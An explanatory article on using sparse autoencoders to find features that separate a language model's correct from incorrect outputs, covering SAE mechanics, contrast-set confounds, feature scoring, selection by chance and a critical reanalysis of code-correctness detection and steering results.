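# Contrastive feature discovery in sparse autoencoders and transfer across languages

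## Background: sparse autoencoders, correctness and transfer

Contrastive feature discovery is a method for finding signals inside a language model that accompany some property of its output. Researchers collect two groups of outputs, usually correct and incorrect answers, and record the model's internal state for each output. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network, represents each state as a short list of active features out of many thousands. Features that are active far more often in one group than in the other become candidates for an internal signal of error. Because a candidate may instead reflect a quirk of the questions or their language, researchers also test it on datasets and languages not used to select it. Success there would be some evidence that the model represents the accuracy of its answers in a general form. The strength of this evidence depends on exactly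 what transferred and on what "correct" meant in the experiment.

### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called activations. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, for instance, has 36 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer. Studies of correctness usually use activations from the residual stream, a running total that each layer takes its input from and adds its result to.

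Reading this state neuron by neuron fails because a neuron, a single unit of the network that outputs one number, can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An observer who sees this neuron fire cannot tell which of the four is present.

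A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more properties of its input than it has dimensions by giving each property a direction across many neurons and letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a tiny network with five properties to represent in two dimensions. When the properties were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80 percent of the time, the network represented four of them as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 percent it represented all five, spread out like a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, since activity along one direction looks like weak activity along its neighbours. This interference stays low when properties are rare because they seldom occur together.

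Bricken and colleagues calculated that, even in a network without superposition, a neuron that represents two properties ambiguously can give a lower prediction loss than a neuron that represents one property cleanly (about 0.7 against 0.8 in their example). They concluded that designing a language model so that each neuron represents one property would not work, and that it was better to decompose the activations of a trained model.

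### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $n$ entries. An SAE with $M$ features, where $M$ is much larger than $n$, consists of an encoder and a decoder, which Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns $x$ into $M$ activations, one per feature, most of which are zero. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of feature $i$, written $d_i$. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation and adds up the results to produce $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$.

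The function $\sigma$ produces the zeros in $f(x)$. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest values, while a JumpReLU SAE sets to zero every value below its feature's learned threshold. Training a JumpReLU SAE minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$. The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active feature.

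An invented example with $n = 2$ and $M = 3$ shows the arithmetic. Let the directions be $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $d_3 = (-0.8, 0.6)$. Let the encoder use the same three vectors as its rows, with biases of zero and a threshold of 1.5 for every feature. Suppose the model produces $x = (1.3, 1.6)$. Multiplying $x$ by each row gives 1.3, 2.06 and −0.08. Only 2.06 exceeds the threshold, so $f(x) = (0, 2.06, 0)$, and the decoder returns $2.06 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.236, 1.648)$. The squared error is 0.0064. The value of 1.3 for feature 1 is interference, because $d_1$ and $d_2$ overlap. If the threshold were zero, feature 1 would also be active, the reconstruction would be $(2.536, 1.648)$, and the squared error would rise to 1.53.

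The SAE learns from the model's activations on unlabelled text, and its training loss doesn't refer to right and wrong answers. Correctness enters only later, when researchers compare the SAE's features on two groups of outputs. The loss also doesn't require a feature to match a human concept, so Lieberum and colleagues call the units "latents" and reserve "feature" for the concepts that the model supposedly represents. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both.

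Many features are easy to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, a blinded human evaluator rated the features of a small model much more interpretable than its neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a feature that responds to some apostrophes, while separate features respond to those in words like "we'll" and "don't". What seems like one concept to a person may therefore be spread over several features, and a search for a single feature that marks errors may miss others that also do.

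Training SAEs for a whole model takes a lot of computation and storage. Gemma Scope used more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3, and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. Most researchers therefore use a public collection. Google DeepMind followed Gemma Scope with *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a suite for its newer Gemma 3 models, and Alibaba's Qwen Team released *Qwen-Scope* (2026).

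| Collection | Models | Layers | Features per SAE | Sparsity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, 27B | All for 2B and 9B, three for 27B | About 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | All | About 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | All | About 32,000 to 128,000 | TopK, with k of 50 or 100 |

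Gemma Scope and Qwen-Scope mostly cover base models, which have learned to continue text but are not trained as assistants. Gemma Scope 2 adds SAEs for every assistant model. None of these models exceeds 35 billion parameters, so results from the collections concern small and mid-sized open models. The languages in the training text may affect which features an SAE contains. Expectations for SAEs have also cooled. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team mentions that it has given fundamental research on tools like SAEs a lower priority.

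### From truth directions to SAE features

Researchers contrasted raw activations before they contrasted SAE features. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave Meta's LLaMA-2 models simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They averaged the activations over the true statements and over the false ones, then subtracted the second average from the first: $\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$. They used $\theta$ as a probe, a detector that classifies a new statement by the position of its raw activations along $\theta$, without an SAE. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied the comparison to SAE features. They measured how often each feature was active on names of players, films, songs and cities that the model could give correct facts about, and how often on names that it could not. The difference is the feature's separation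 score. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, adapted the procedure to programs that work and programs that fail. The advantage of using SAE features is that researchers get a ranked list they can inspect and manipulate one feature at a time, whereas subtracting raw activations gives a single direction that mixes all the differences between the two groups.

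### Steering, ablation, controls and AUROC

Steering adds a feature's direction $d$ to the activations $x$ while the model generates, $x \leftarrow x + \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Ferrando and colleagues used values of $\alpha$ from 400 to 550, around twice the norm of the activation vector.

Ablation removes a feature's contribution from the activations. A more drastic form, weight orthogonalization, edits every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none can write along the feature's direction $d$. Because feature directions overlap, this also removes part of other features' contributions.

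Disturbances of this size can change a model's behaviour whatever their direction. A random control repeats the intervention with randomly chosen features, and only the difference between the two results is evidence for the selected feature. Ferrando and colleagues steered with ten random features at the same layer and strength. Tahimic and Cheng used a weaker control, a single feature unrelated to correctness from layer 1, whereas the features they tested came from layers 16 and 25. Orthogonalizing the weights against this feature still broke 19.0 percent of the programs that the model had previously got right.

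AUROC measures detection as the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong output above a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Tahimic and Cheng report about 0.6 for their features, which means the features rank roughly six pairs in ten correctly.

### What "correct" can mean

A feature chosen by contrasting labelled outputs reflects whatever the labels measure, and not all studies use labels that measure the same thing.

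"Correct" often means that the output passed a grader. Tahimic and Cheng count a program as correct if it passes all three of the tests supplied with the problem. For Marks and Tegmark, it means that a statement is true. They explicitly exclude correct question answering, since "What country is Paris in? France" is not a statement with a truth value. They also exclude compliance with instructions, since a model can comply by giving a false answer on request. Ferrando and colleagues instead study whether the model has the knowledge needed. They label a name as known if the model gets at least two facts about it right and unknown if it gets all of them wrong, and they discard the cases in between. They acknowledge that a model may guess facts about a name it does not know, or fail to recall facts about one it does.

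Suppose a model is asked "In which country is Mandalay?" and the reference answer is "Myanmar". If the model has learned where Mandalay is but answers "Burma", its answer is true, but a grader that compares strings marks it wrong. A second model, which has learned nothing about Mandalay, might pick an Asian country based on the sound of the name and happen to answer "Myanmar", which is true and passes the grader. A third model answers "Myanmar" in English but "India" in Swahili. The Swahili answer is false and fails the grader, though the model evidently has the knowledge in some form. Researchers call a question discordant when a model answers it correctly in one language but not in another.

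The example also shows why grading needs more care when a study spans several languages. Spelling variants, transliterations and alternative names differ between languages, so a string comparison can be lenient in English and strict in Arabic. A feature that appears to separate right from wrong answers may then partly separate expected from unexpected forms of an answer.

### Languages and the two kinds of transfer

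In most of this research, "language" means a natural language such as English or Korean, though some studies include programming languages. Researchers select features in the source language and then test them in the target language. Tahimic and Cheng work only in Python, so their main results do not concern transfer between languages. Marks and Tegmark test their probes on statements like "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", but the sentences are in English, so this tests transfer across topics rather than languages.

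Detection transfers when a detector built in one setting still separates right from wrong in another. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y", "x is smaller than y") classified the Spanish vocabulary statements with over 95 percent accuracy in the larger models. But a detector can also transfer because both settings share a confound. A probe trained to distinguish probable from improbable text, without truth labels, also did well on the Spanish statements, where truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95. It did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be the less probable ones, such as statements with "not". Transfer is therefore the strongest evidence that a detector tracks correctness when the source setting's confounds don't hold in the target setting.

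Transfer of causal effect means that steering or ablating along a direction found in one setting changes the model's behaviour in another. Good detection does not guarantee it. Marks and Tegmark used statements about cities to derive two directions in LLaMA-2-13B, one from the difference of means and one from logistic regression. Probes based on the two directions had very similar accuracy on the Spanish statements. But adding the difference-of-means direction to the activations of false statements closed 77 percent of the gap between how the model judged false and true statements, while adding the logistic regression direction closed 13 percent.

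A direction can also detect truth poorly but steer well. The difference of means between probable and improbable text is a poor detector of truth in general, yet it closed 70 percent of the same gap, perhaps because probability and truth are so closely correlated in the Spanish statements. Tahimic and Cheng separate detection from steering in their method, using one pair of features to predict whether a program will fail and another pair to steer.

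## How features are selected from correct and incorrect outputs

Studies that search for correctness features differ in their choices but mostly follow the same procedure. Tahimic and Cheng carried out their search on Gemma 2 2B, a small base model from Google, as follows:

1. They gave the model programming problems from a benchmark of 1,000. Each prompt contained a description of the task, three tests and the line "# Solution:", which gets a base model to start writing code. They set the sampling temperature to zero, so the model always wrote the same program for the same prompt.
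2. They ran the tests. The model solved 29.9 percent of the problems.
3. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code.
4. They encoded these activations with the Gemma Scope SAEs for all 26 layers.
5. They discarded every feature that was active on more than 2 percent of tokens in a sample of general text, since such features probably follow broad patterns of language.
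6. They scored the remaining features on half of the problems, comparing the activations that preceded working programs with those that preceded failing ones.
7. They kept the top-scoring features, two for prediction and two for steering.
8. They used another 10 percent of the problems to set thresholds and steering strengths, and the last 40 percent for testing.

The grading step alone can change many labels. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), Brzezinka asked four Polish language models from the Bielik family about 42 famous athletes and sampled five answers per athlete. A strict language-model judge accepted all five answers from the largest Bielik model for 19 athletes. A softer rubric, which tolerated harmless omissions and truncated answers, raised the number to 33. Some of the answers that the strict judge marked wrong had been cut off at the 64-token limit, so a feature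 selected with those labels might partly detect long answers.

### Contrast sets and their confounds

The most direct contrast set is the model's own graded outputs. Its weakness is that the questions a model gets right differ from those it gets wrong in many ways besides the outcome. Suppose researchers pool 150 English and 150 Swahili questions, and the model answers 80 percent of the English questions correctly but 20 percent of the Swahili ones. A feature that is active on all English text and no Swahili text is then active on 120 of the 150 correct outputs and 30 of the 150 incorrect ones. Its separation score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, even though it doesn't help predict correctness within either language.

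The same arithmetic applies to easy and hard questions, to two topics, or to two formats such as multiple choice and free text. Researchers can detect the problem by computing the score within each group, where this feature would score zero. This works well for language, topic and format, but less well for difficulty, because the questions a model gets wrong are the ones that are difficult for it. Researchers can match questions on visible signs of difficulty, such as the number of steps in the solution, but the contrast still includes the differences in difficulty that those signs miss.

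In *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) pair a correct answer in one language with an incorrect answer to the same problem in another. This holds the problem constant, but it also means that all the correct answers are in one language and all the incorrect ones are in the other.

Ferrando and colleagues contrasted known and unknown entities as a stand-in for correct and incorrect answers. This makes sense if models mostly invent facts about things they don't recognise. But a model can recognise a name and still get the facts wrong, and Brzezinka's experiments, which used raw activations rather than an SAE, suggest that recognition and correctness differ substantially. For each of four kinds of entity (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), Brzezinka collected 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones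 and 42 invented ones. Probes separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, and simple measures of how concentrated the activations were reached 0.95 to 1.00. The concentration measures separated famous from obscure names equally well, so the invented spellings weren't responsible.

Right and wrong answers about the famous athletes were much harder to tell apart. The best probe reached 0.93, for the largest model, but results varied with the model and the grading threshold, and one probe's score could have been due to chance. The smallest model represented familiarity almost perfectly, yet the strict judge did not accept its full set of answers for any of the 42 athletes. A feature selected on known and unknown entities may therefore detect familiarity, which helps a model answer correctly but does not guarantee that it will.

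Brzezinka's data also contain a clear format confound. The prompts asked "Who is ...?" about people and "What is ...?" about cities. Probes trained on one kind of entity generally worked on the others, and the only large drops involved cities. When Brzezinka asked the same neutral question about cities and writers, transfer into cities rose to at least 0.999, so the wording of the question had caused the drop.

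A third option is text that the model did not write. Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements are an example, and Brzezinka credits Azaria and Mitchell (2023) with first showing that a classifier on hidden activations can predict whether a statement is true. Researchers who write both groups themselves can match length, format and topic almost exactly by changing one word, such as the name of a country. The remaining confound is the text's probability, which was nearly the same as truth in Marks and Tegmark's Spanish vocabulary statements. Reading a false sentence also differs from being about to write one. A model could represent that "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false without having any internal signal that accompanies its own mistakes.

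### How many selected features are surface cues

A study of step-by-step reasoning gives an idea of how common such confounds are. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), Ma, Liang and colleagues selected the 100 features that differed most between text with such reasoning and text without it. For each feature, they found the tokens on which it was most active in the reasoning text, then inserted a few of them into the other text. Between 45 and 90 percent of the features became active, depending on the model, layer and dataset. These percentages are somewhat inflated because they counted the strongest effect among several ways of inserting the tokens. For each remaining feature, a language model wrote text without reasoning that activated it and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. None of the features met their criteria for tracking reasoning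 itself.

They also give a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to pick out surface cues. Suppose an activation vector has the form

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a cue that appears in all reasoning text, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is a random vector spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, standing for everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another. The code $z$ minimises $\lVert h - Wz \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, where the columns of $W$ are the true directions and the second term penalises the total size of the activations. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected squared length recovered from the varying part is at most

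$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

When $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalty shortens the cue from 1 to 0.9 for every $k$. With 100 other directions, $u$ is 1 and the code keeps at most 48 percent of the varying part's squared length. The limit is 5 percent with 400 directions and 0.3 percent with 900. The penalty removes most of the varying part because it removes small values, and the varying part is spread over so many directions that its value in each is small.

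Ma and colleagues use this simplified model to motivate their experiments. It assumes that the SAE already has the right directions, and its penalty differs from the one used for Gemma Scope, though they prove a similar result for TopK. If the result carries over to correctness, the danger is greatest when correct outputs share a simple cue, such as a neatly formatted final line, but what makes them correct varies from problem to problem.

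### Which token to read

An SAE produces a separate list of feature activations for every token, so researchers have to choose one token or combine several. Tahimic and Cheng use the activations at the last token of the prompt. Their prompts all end with the same line, so any difference at that position must come from what the model has carried forward from the problem.

Reading features at the end of the prompt also limits what they can detect. A language model computes the activations at a token only from that token and the ones before it, so the activations at the end of the prompt cannot depend on the length or format of the answer. But they are also identical each time the model answers the same question, whether the answer is correct or not. A feature read there can only separate questions that the model tends to get right from questions that it tends to get wrong.

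To detect an error in a particular answer, researchers have to read tokens within that answer. Brzezinka cites work by Orgad and colleagues (2025) that found information about truth concentrated in the tokens that give the exact answer, such as the name of the city in a longer sentence. Those tokens differ between outputs, so reading them makes the wording of the answer a possible confound.

Other studies combine activations across all tokens. Ma and colleagues take each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) does the same before ranking the features. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, add up each feature's activations over all tokens, then set the total to 1 if it exceeds 1 and to 0 otherwise. They found that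 this worked about as well as more elaborate versions for tasks such as detecting toxic text.

Summing a feature's activations across tokens tends to give longer answers higher scores. Ma and colleagues chose the maximum partly to reduce this effect, but the maximum also tends to rise with length. Suppose a feature is active on 1 percent of tokens at random, regardless of correctness. The chance that it is active at least once is 39 percent in an answer of 50 tokens and 87 percent in an answer of 200. If wrong answers tend to be longer, the feature will seem to detect errors.

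### Scoring the features

Suppose a contrast set has $n^{+}$ correct and $n^{-}$ incorrect outputs. For feature $j$, let $f_j^{+}$ and $f_j^{-}$ be the shares of correct and incorrect outputs on which it is active, $\mu_j^{+}$ and $\mu_j^{-}$ its average activations, and $\sigma_j^{+}$ and $\sigma_j^{-}$ the standard deviations. The separation score is

$$s_j = f_j^{+} - f_j^{-}$$

A feature that is active on 40 of 100 correct outputs and 44 of 200 incorrect ones has a score of 0.40 − 0.22 = 0.18. To find features that are active more often on incorrect outputs, researchers reverse the subtraction.

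The mean difference also takes account of how strongly the feature is active:

$$\Delta_j = \mu_j^{+} - \mu_j^{-}$$

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) ranks features by the absolute value of this difference at the last token, so that features for either group can come out on top. The t-statistic divides the difference by an estimate of its random error:

$$t_j = \frac{\mu_j^{+} - \mu_j^{-}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_j^{+})^2/n^{+} + (\sigma_j^{-})^2/n^{-}}}$$

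The correlation with accuracy sets $y_i = 1$ for a correct output and $y_i = 0$ for an incorrect one, and compares $y_i$ with the feature's activation $a_{ij}$ on that output:

$$r_j = \frac{\sum_i (a_{ij} - \bar{a}_j)(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_{ij} - \bar{a}_j)^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Ma and colleagues use Cohen's d, the mean difference divided by the standard deviation pooled over both groups. On a given contrast set, t, d and r usually rank features in nearly the same order, because all three divide the mean difference by some measure of spread. Only t grows with the number of outputs, so t-values from studies of different sizes aren't comparable.

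The separation score and the mean difference can rank features very differently. The table below compares three invented features. Feature A, from the example, has an average activation of 2 when active (standard deviation 0.5) on both correct and incorrect outputs. Feature B is active on every output, with an average of 5 on correct outputs and 4 on incorrect ones (standard deviation 2). Feature C is also always active, with averages of 60 and 57 (standard deviation 20).

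| Feature | Separation score | Mean difference | t, all outputs | t, non-zero activations only | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | 0.36 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| B | 0 | 1.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.23 |
| C | 0 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.07 |

Feature A ranks first by separation score because it is the only one that switches on and off. Feature C ranks first by mean difference because its activations are large, although they overlap almost entirely between the two groups. Feature B ranks first by t-statistic and correlation.

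The column for non-zero activations matters because Tahimic and Cheng average only over the outputs on which a feature is active. Feature A therefore scores zero, because its only information is whether it is active, and the average leaves out the outputs on which it is inactive. They use t-statistics to select features for prediction because they treat confidence as a matter of degree. For steering, they want a feature that works roughly like an on/off switch, so they use separation scores.

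### Features of text embeddings

In *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026), Ki, Duh and Carpuat used the correlation to select features in ten languages, but they trained their SAEs on the output of LaBSE, a separate model that turns text in many languages into vectors. They had four models solve maths problems, split the written reasoning into chunks of up to 400 words, and ran each chunk through LaBSE. They labelled each chunk by whether the final answer was correct, and kept the 20 features that correlated most strongly with that label, positively or negatively. GPT-4o then described each feature in words. In German, for example, traces that repeated the same phrase verbatim were 82 percentage points less accurate than other traces.

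These features describe a model's output text. The same text from a human or another model would give the same LaBSE vectors and so the same features. The features can suggest ideas about what good reasoning looks like, but they aren't evidence about the internal state of the model that wrote the text, and researchers cannot use them to steer it. Ki and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each model and language, so feature numbers don't correspond across languages. They also print the examples that overlap least between languages, which may make the languages look more different than they are.

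Ki and colleagues define "separation score" differently, as the accuracy when a concept is present minus the accuracy when it is absent. For feature A, accuracy is 40 out of 84 when the feature is active and 60 out of 216 when it isn't, a difference of 20 percentage points. If the contrast set had ten times as many incorrect outputs, with the feature active on the same share of them, that difference would shrink to 5 points, but the separation score as defined earlier would still be 0.18.

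### Selecting across kinds of entity

Ferrando and colleagues required their features to work for all four kinds of entity they studied. They took the names from the database Wikidata and read the activations of Gemma 2 2B and 9B at the last token of each. After computing a separation score for each feature and each kind of entity, they selected the feature $j$ in layer $l$ that satisfied

$$\arg\max_{l,j}\; \min_{t}\; s_{l,j}^{\,t}$$

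where $t$ stands for the kind of entity. A feature with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 counts as 0.1 and loses to a feature that scores 0.4 on all four. This excludes features that only recognise, say, well-known basketball players. The same rule would work with languages in place of kinds of entity.

The best scores rose through the early layers of Gemma 2 2B and levelled off from about layer 9. As a check, Ferrando and colleagues tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the unknown-entity features were active more often on these titles and the known-entity features less often.

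They then steered the assistant version of the model while it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. With the unknown-entity feature added, Gemma 2 2B refused nearly every question for every kind of entity. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals, and adding the known-entity feature reduced them slightly. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Steering with the unknown-entity feature also made later parts of the model attend less to the entity's name, including the parts that normally retrieve facts about it. This is fairly good evidence that the model uses the feature to decide whether to answer, but it doesn't show whether the model's answers are correct.

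Ferrando and colleagues therefore ran a second search on actual answers, leaving out refusals. They read the activations just before the answer and again ranked each feature by its lowest t-statistic across entity types. The best feature in an assistant version of the first-generation Gemma 2B separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.73 on test data. In ordinary text, this feature was active on phrases such as "remains under investigation" and "was not disclosed". It seems to represent missing information, so it may well fail to detect errors the model makes confidently.

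### Selection by luck

A search over enough features will find some that separate the two groups by accident. Tahimic and Cheng searched 26 layers with about 16,384 features each, or $N = 425{,}984$ comparisons. If no feature had any relation to correctness and all the t-statistics were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the largest would on average be about

$$\sqrt{2\ln N} - \frac{\ln\ln N + \ln 4\pi}{2\sqrt{2\ln N}} + \frac{0.577}{\sqrt{2\ln N}} \approx 5.09 - 0.50 + 0.11 = 4.7$$

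The best feature for predicting correct programs had a t-statistic of 5.09, and the best for predicting incorrect ones had 5.68. Under these assumptions, the highest t-statistic among 426,000 features would reach at least 5.09 by chance in about 7.5 percent of searches, and at least 5.68 in about 0.3 percent. A t-statistic of 5 would be very strong evidence for a single feature chosen in advance, but it is unremarkable as the highest of so many.

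The assumptions are not exactly right. Many features are correlated, both within a layer and between neighbouring layers, which reduces the effective number of comparisons, as does the filter that removes features common in general text. Neither changes the expected maximum much, because it falls slowly as the number of comparisons decreases. With a tenth as many comparisons, it would still be 4.2.

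Averaging over non-zero activations is a bigger problem and has the opposite effect. As printed, Tahimic and Cheng's formula computes averages and standard deviations over non-zero activations but divides by the total number of outputs in each group. Their selection data contained roughly 150 correct and 350 incorrect programs. Suppose a rare feature is active on 10 programs in each group, and its average activation on those programs differs by half a standard deviation between the groups. With 10 values per group, the t-statistic is $0.5/\sqrt{1/10 + 1/10} = 1.1$, which would be unremarkable even if only one feature were tested. The printed formula gives $0.5/\sqrt{1/150 + 1/350} = 5.1$.

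If their code instead divides by the number of non-zero values, rare features are still a problem, because t-statistics from small samples are often extreme. With five values in each group, about one feature in 2,000 would have a t-statistic above 5.04 by chance, or about 200 of the 426,000 features. A threshold of 4.7 is too low under either reading.

The two steering features have separation scores of 0.22 and 0.20. With the same numbers of programs, a feature active on half of all prompts would have a standard error of about 0.049, so 4.7 standard errors would be 0.23, slightly above both scores. This comparison overstates the role of chance, because few SAE features are active that often and rarer features have smaller standard errors.

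Selecting on several groups at once makes it less likely that a useless feature is chosen by chance. Under Ferrando and colleagues' rule, such a feature has to score well in all four groups. Among 426,000 independent useless features, the best would reach only about 1.8 standard errors in all four. Each group contains a quarter of the data, so its standard error is twice as large, and 1.8 corresponds to about 3.5 standard errors on the full data. This is well below the 4.7 that the best useless feature would reach if selection used the full data as a single group.

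Researchers can shuffle the labels to test whether the best feature's score could be due to chance. They keep the activations as they are, randomly reassign the "correct" and "incorrect" labels among the outputs, and repeat the whole search, including the filter and the choice of layer. They do this perhaps a thousand times and record the best score each time. The original feature is convincing if its score is higher than nearly all of these. Because the activations don't change, the test accounts for correlations between features and any oddities of the scoring formula without requiring assumptions about them.

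Brzezinka used this method on raw activations and chose the best layer again after each shuffle of the labels. The 95th percentile of the AUROC values was 0.70 to 0.74. It would have been about 0.60 for a single measure at a layer fixed in advance, with 42 entities in each group. Choosing the best layer therefore accounts for roughly half of the amount by which the 95th percentile exceeds 0.5. Tahimic and Cheng do not report a test with shuffled labels.

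*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also recommends comparisons with a randomised network. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Because they hadn't corrected for the number of comparisons, they found "brain activity" that predicted the people's emotions. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Some of the network's activation patterns correlated with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews at the usual significance level, but a standard correction removed those correlations.

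A randomised network can also reveal when a detector relies only on the wording of the prompts, which shuffled labels cannot. Its activations still depend on the words in the prompt, so a probe may find real differences in wording there. If a detector works as well on the randomised network as on the trained one, it probably uses those differences and nothing the model has learned. This test takes more work for SAE features because an SAE trained on the original activations doesn't fit those of a randomised network.

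Another approach estimates how many of the selected features are false discoveries. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, created an artificial counterpart, called a knockoff, for each of 512 features of a very small language model. The knockoffs have the same correlations with one another as the real features but no link of their own to the labels, which were positive and negative film reviews. Enkhbayar then trained a classifier on both sets. Let $W_j$ be the absolute weight of feature $j$ minus the absolute weight of its knockoff. For a useless feature, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative values estimates how many large positive ones are due to chance. Enkhbayar chose the cutoff so that false discoveries should make up at most 10 percent of the selected features on average, and 129 features passed.

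Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75 percent are noise, but a feature can also fail because it duplicates another or because there is too little data. The guarantee assumes that activations are normally distributed, which is doubtful for features that are mostly zero. The method also required preselecting the 512 most active features out of 32,768, so rare ones could not be selected.

The simplest safeguard against selecting features by luck is to test them on held-out data. A feature that was selected by luck on one half of the problems has no advantage on the other half, so researchers who test one chosen feature there can compare its AUROC with 0.5 without correcting for the number of features they searched. Gallifant and colleagues go further with five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. Tahimic and Cheng held out about 400 problems. If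 their AUROC of about 0.6 comes from those problems, it is roughly three standard errors above 0.5, so the predicting features probably carry a weak but real signal. Researchers cannot determine what that signal represents by using held-out problems from the same benchmark or by shuffling labels. A feature that is active on all English text would pass both tests, because the model would again do better in English on new questions.

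## What the selected features do within one language

If a feature separates correct from incorrect outputs on new questions, researchers could use it to flag likely errors, or change its activation and see whether the model makes fewer errors. Tahimic and Cheng tried both with the features they found in Gemma 2 2B.

### Predicting whether a program will fail

Both of the features that Tahimic and Cheng selected for prediction have an AUROC of about 0.6, but their conclusions rest mostly on another measure, F1. It combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged programs that the detector was right to flag) with recall $R$ (the share of the programs it should flag that it does flag):

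$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The feature for incorrect programs reached 0.821 and the feature for correct programs 0.504. The paper concludes that the model represents errors as detectable anomalies but has no comparable representation of correctness, and suggests using the error feature to alert developers when they review code.

F1 depends heavily on how common errors are. A detector that labels every program incorrect has a recall of 1 and a precision of $p$, the share of programs that are wrong, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. Gemma 2 2B failed 70.1 percent of the problems, which gives an F1 of 0.824. The error feature does slightly worse than this baseline, which uses no information from the model.

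| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every program incorrect | 0.701 | 1 | 0.824 |
| Feature for incorrect programs | 0.703 | 0.985 | 0.821 |
| Calls every program correct | 0.299 | 1 | 0.460 |
| Feature for correct programs | 0.362 | 0.828 | 0.504 |

The published percentages all fit a test set of 388 programs, of which 272 fail and 116 work. If that is right, the error feature flags 381 of the 388, and four of the seven it doesn't flag also fail. A developer who relied on it would have to review almost every program. The feature for correct programs is more selective, since it flags 83 percent of the working programs and 62 percent of the failing ones. At these thresholds, the asymmetry between the two features is the opposite of the one Tahimic and Cheng describe.

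They also found that the F1 for errors rose from 0.821 to 0.986 as they raised the sampling temperature from 0 to 1.4, which makes the model's choice of words more random. They took this as a sign that error detection is robust. However, the feature's activation at the end of the prompt is the same at every temperature, so only the labels can change, and more programs fail when the model writes more randomly. If 97.2 percent of programs failed at a temperature of 1.4, the detector that marks every program as incorrect would also score 0.986.

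For clues to what the features represent, Tahimic and Cheng looked at which output tokens each one makes more likely. The error feature mostly promotes variants of "None", Python's word for an empty value. It also promotes some tokens from other languages, which they took as evidence that the feature mixes unrelated meanings. But one of these tokens is "なし", Japanese for "none", so part of the apparent mixture may be a single meaning in two languages.

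### Steering and removing the code features

For steering, Tahimic and Cheng used the feature with the highest separation score for correct programs. Adding its direction fixed 4.04 percent of the failing programs and broke 14.66 percent of the working ones. On the same reading of the test set, these are 11 programs fixed and 17 broken, so the pass rate falls from 29.9 to 28.4 percent. If the two rates stayed the same on other problems, constant steering would help only when

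$$0.0404\,p > 0.1466\,(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.784$$

so the model would have to fail more than 78 percent of its problems.

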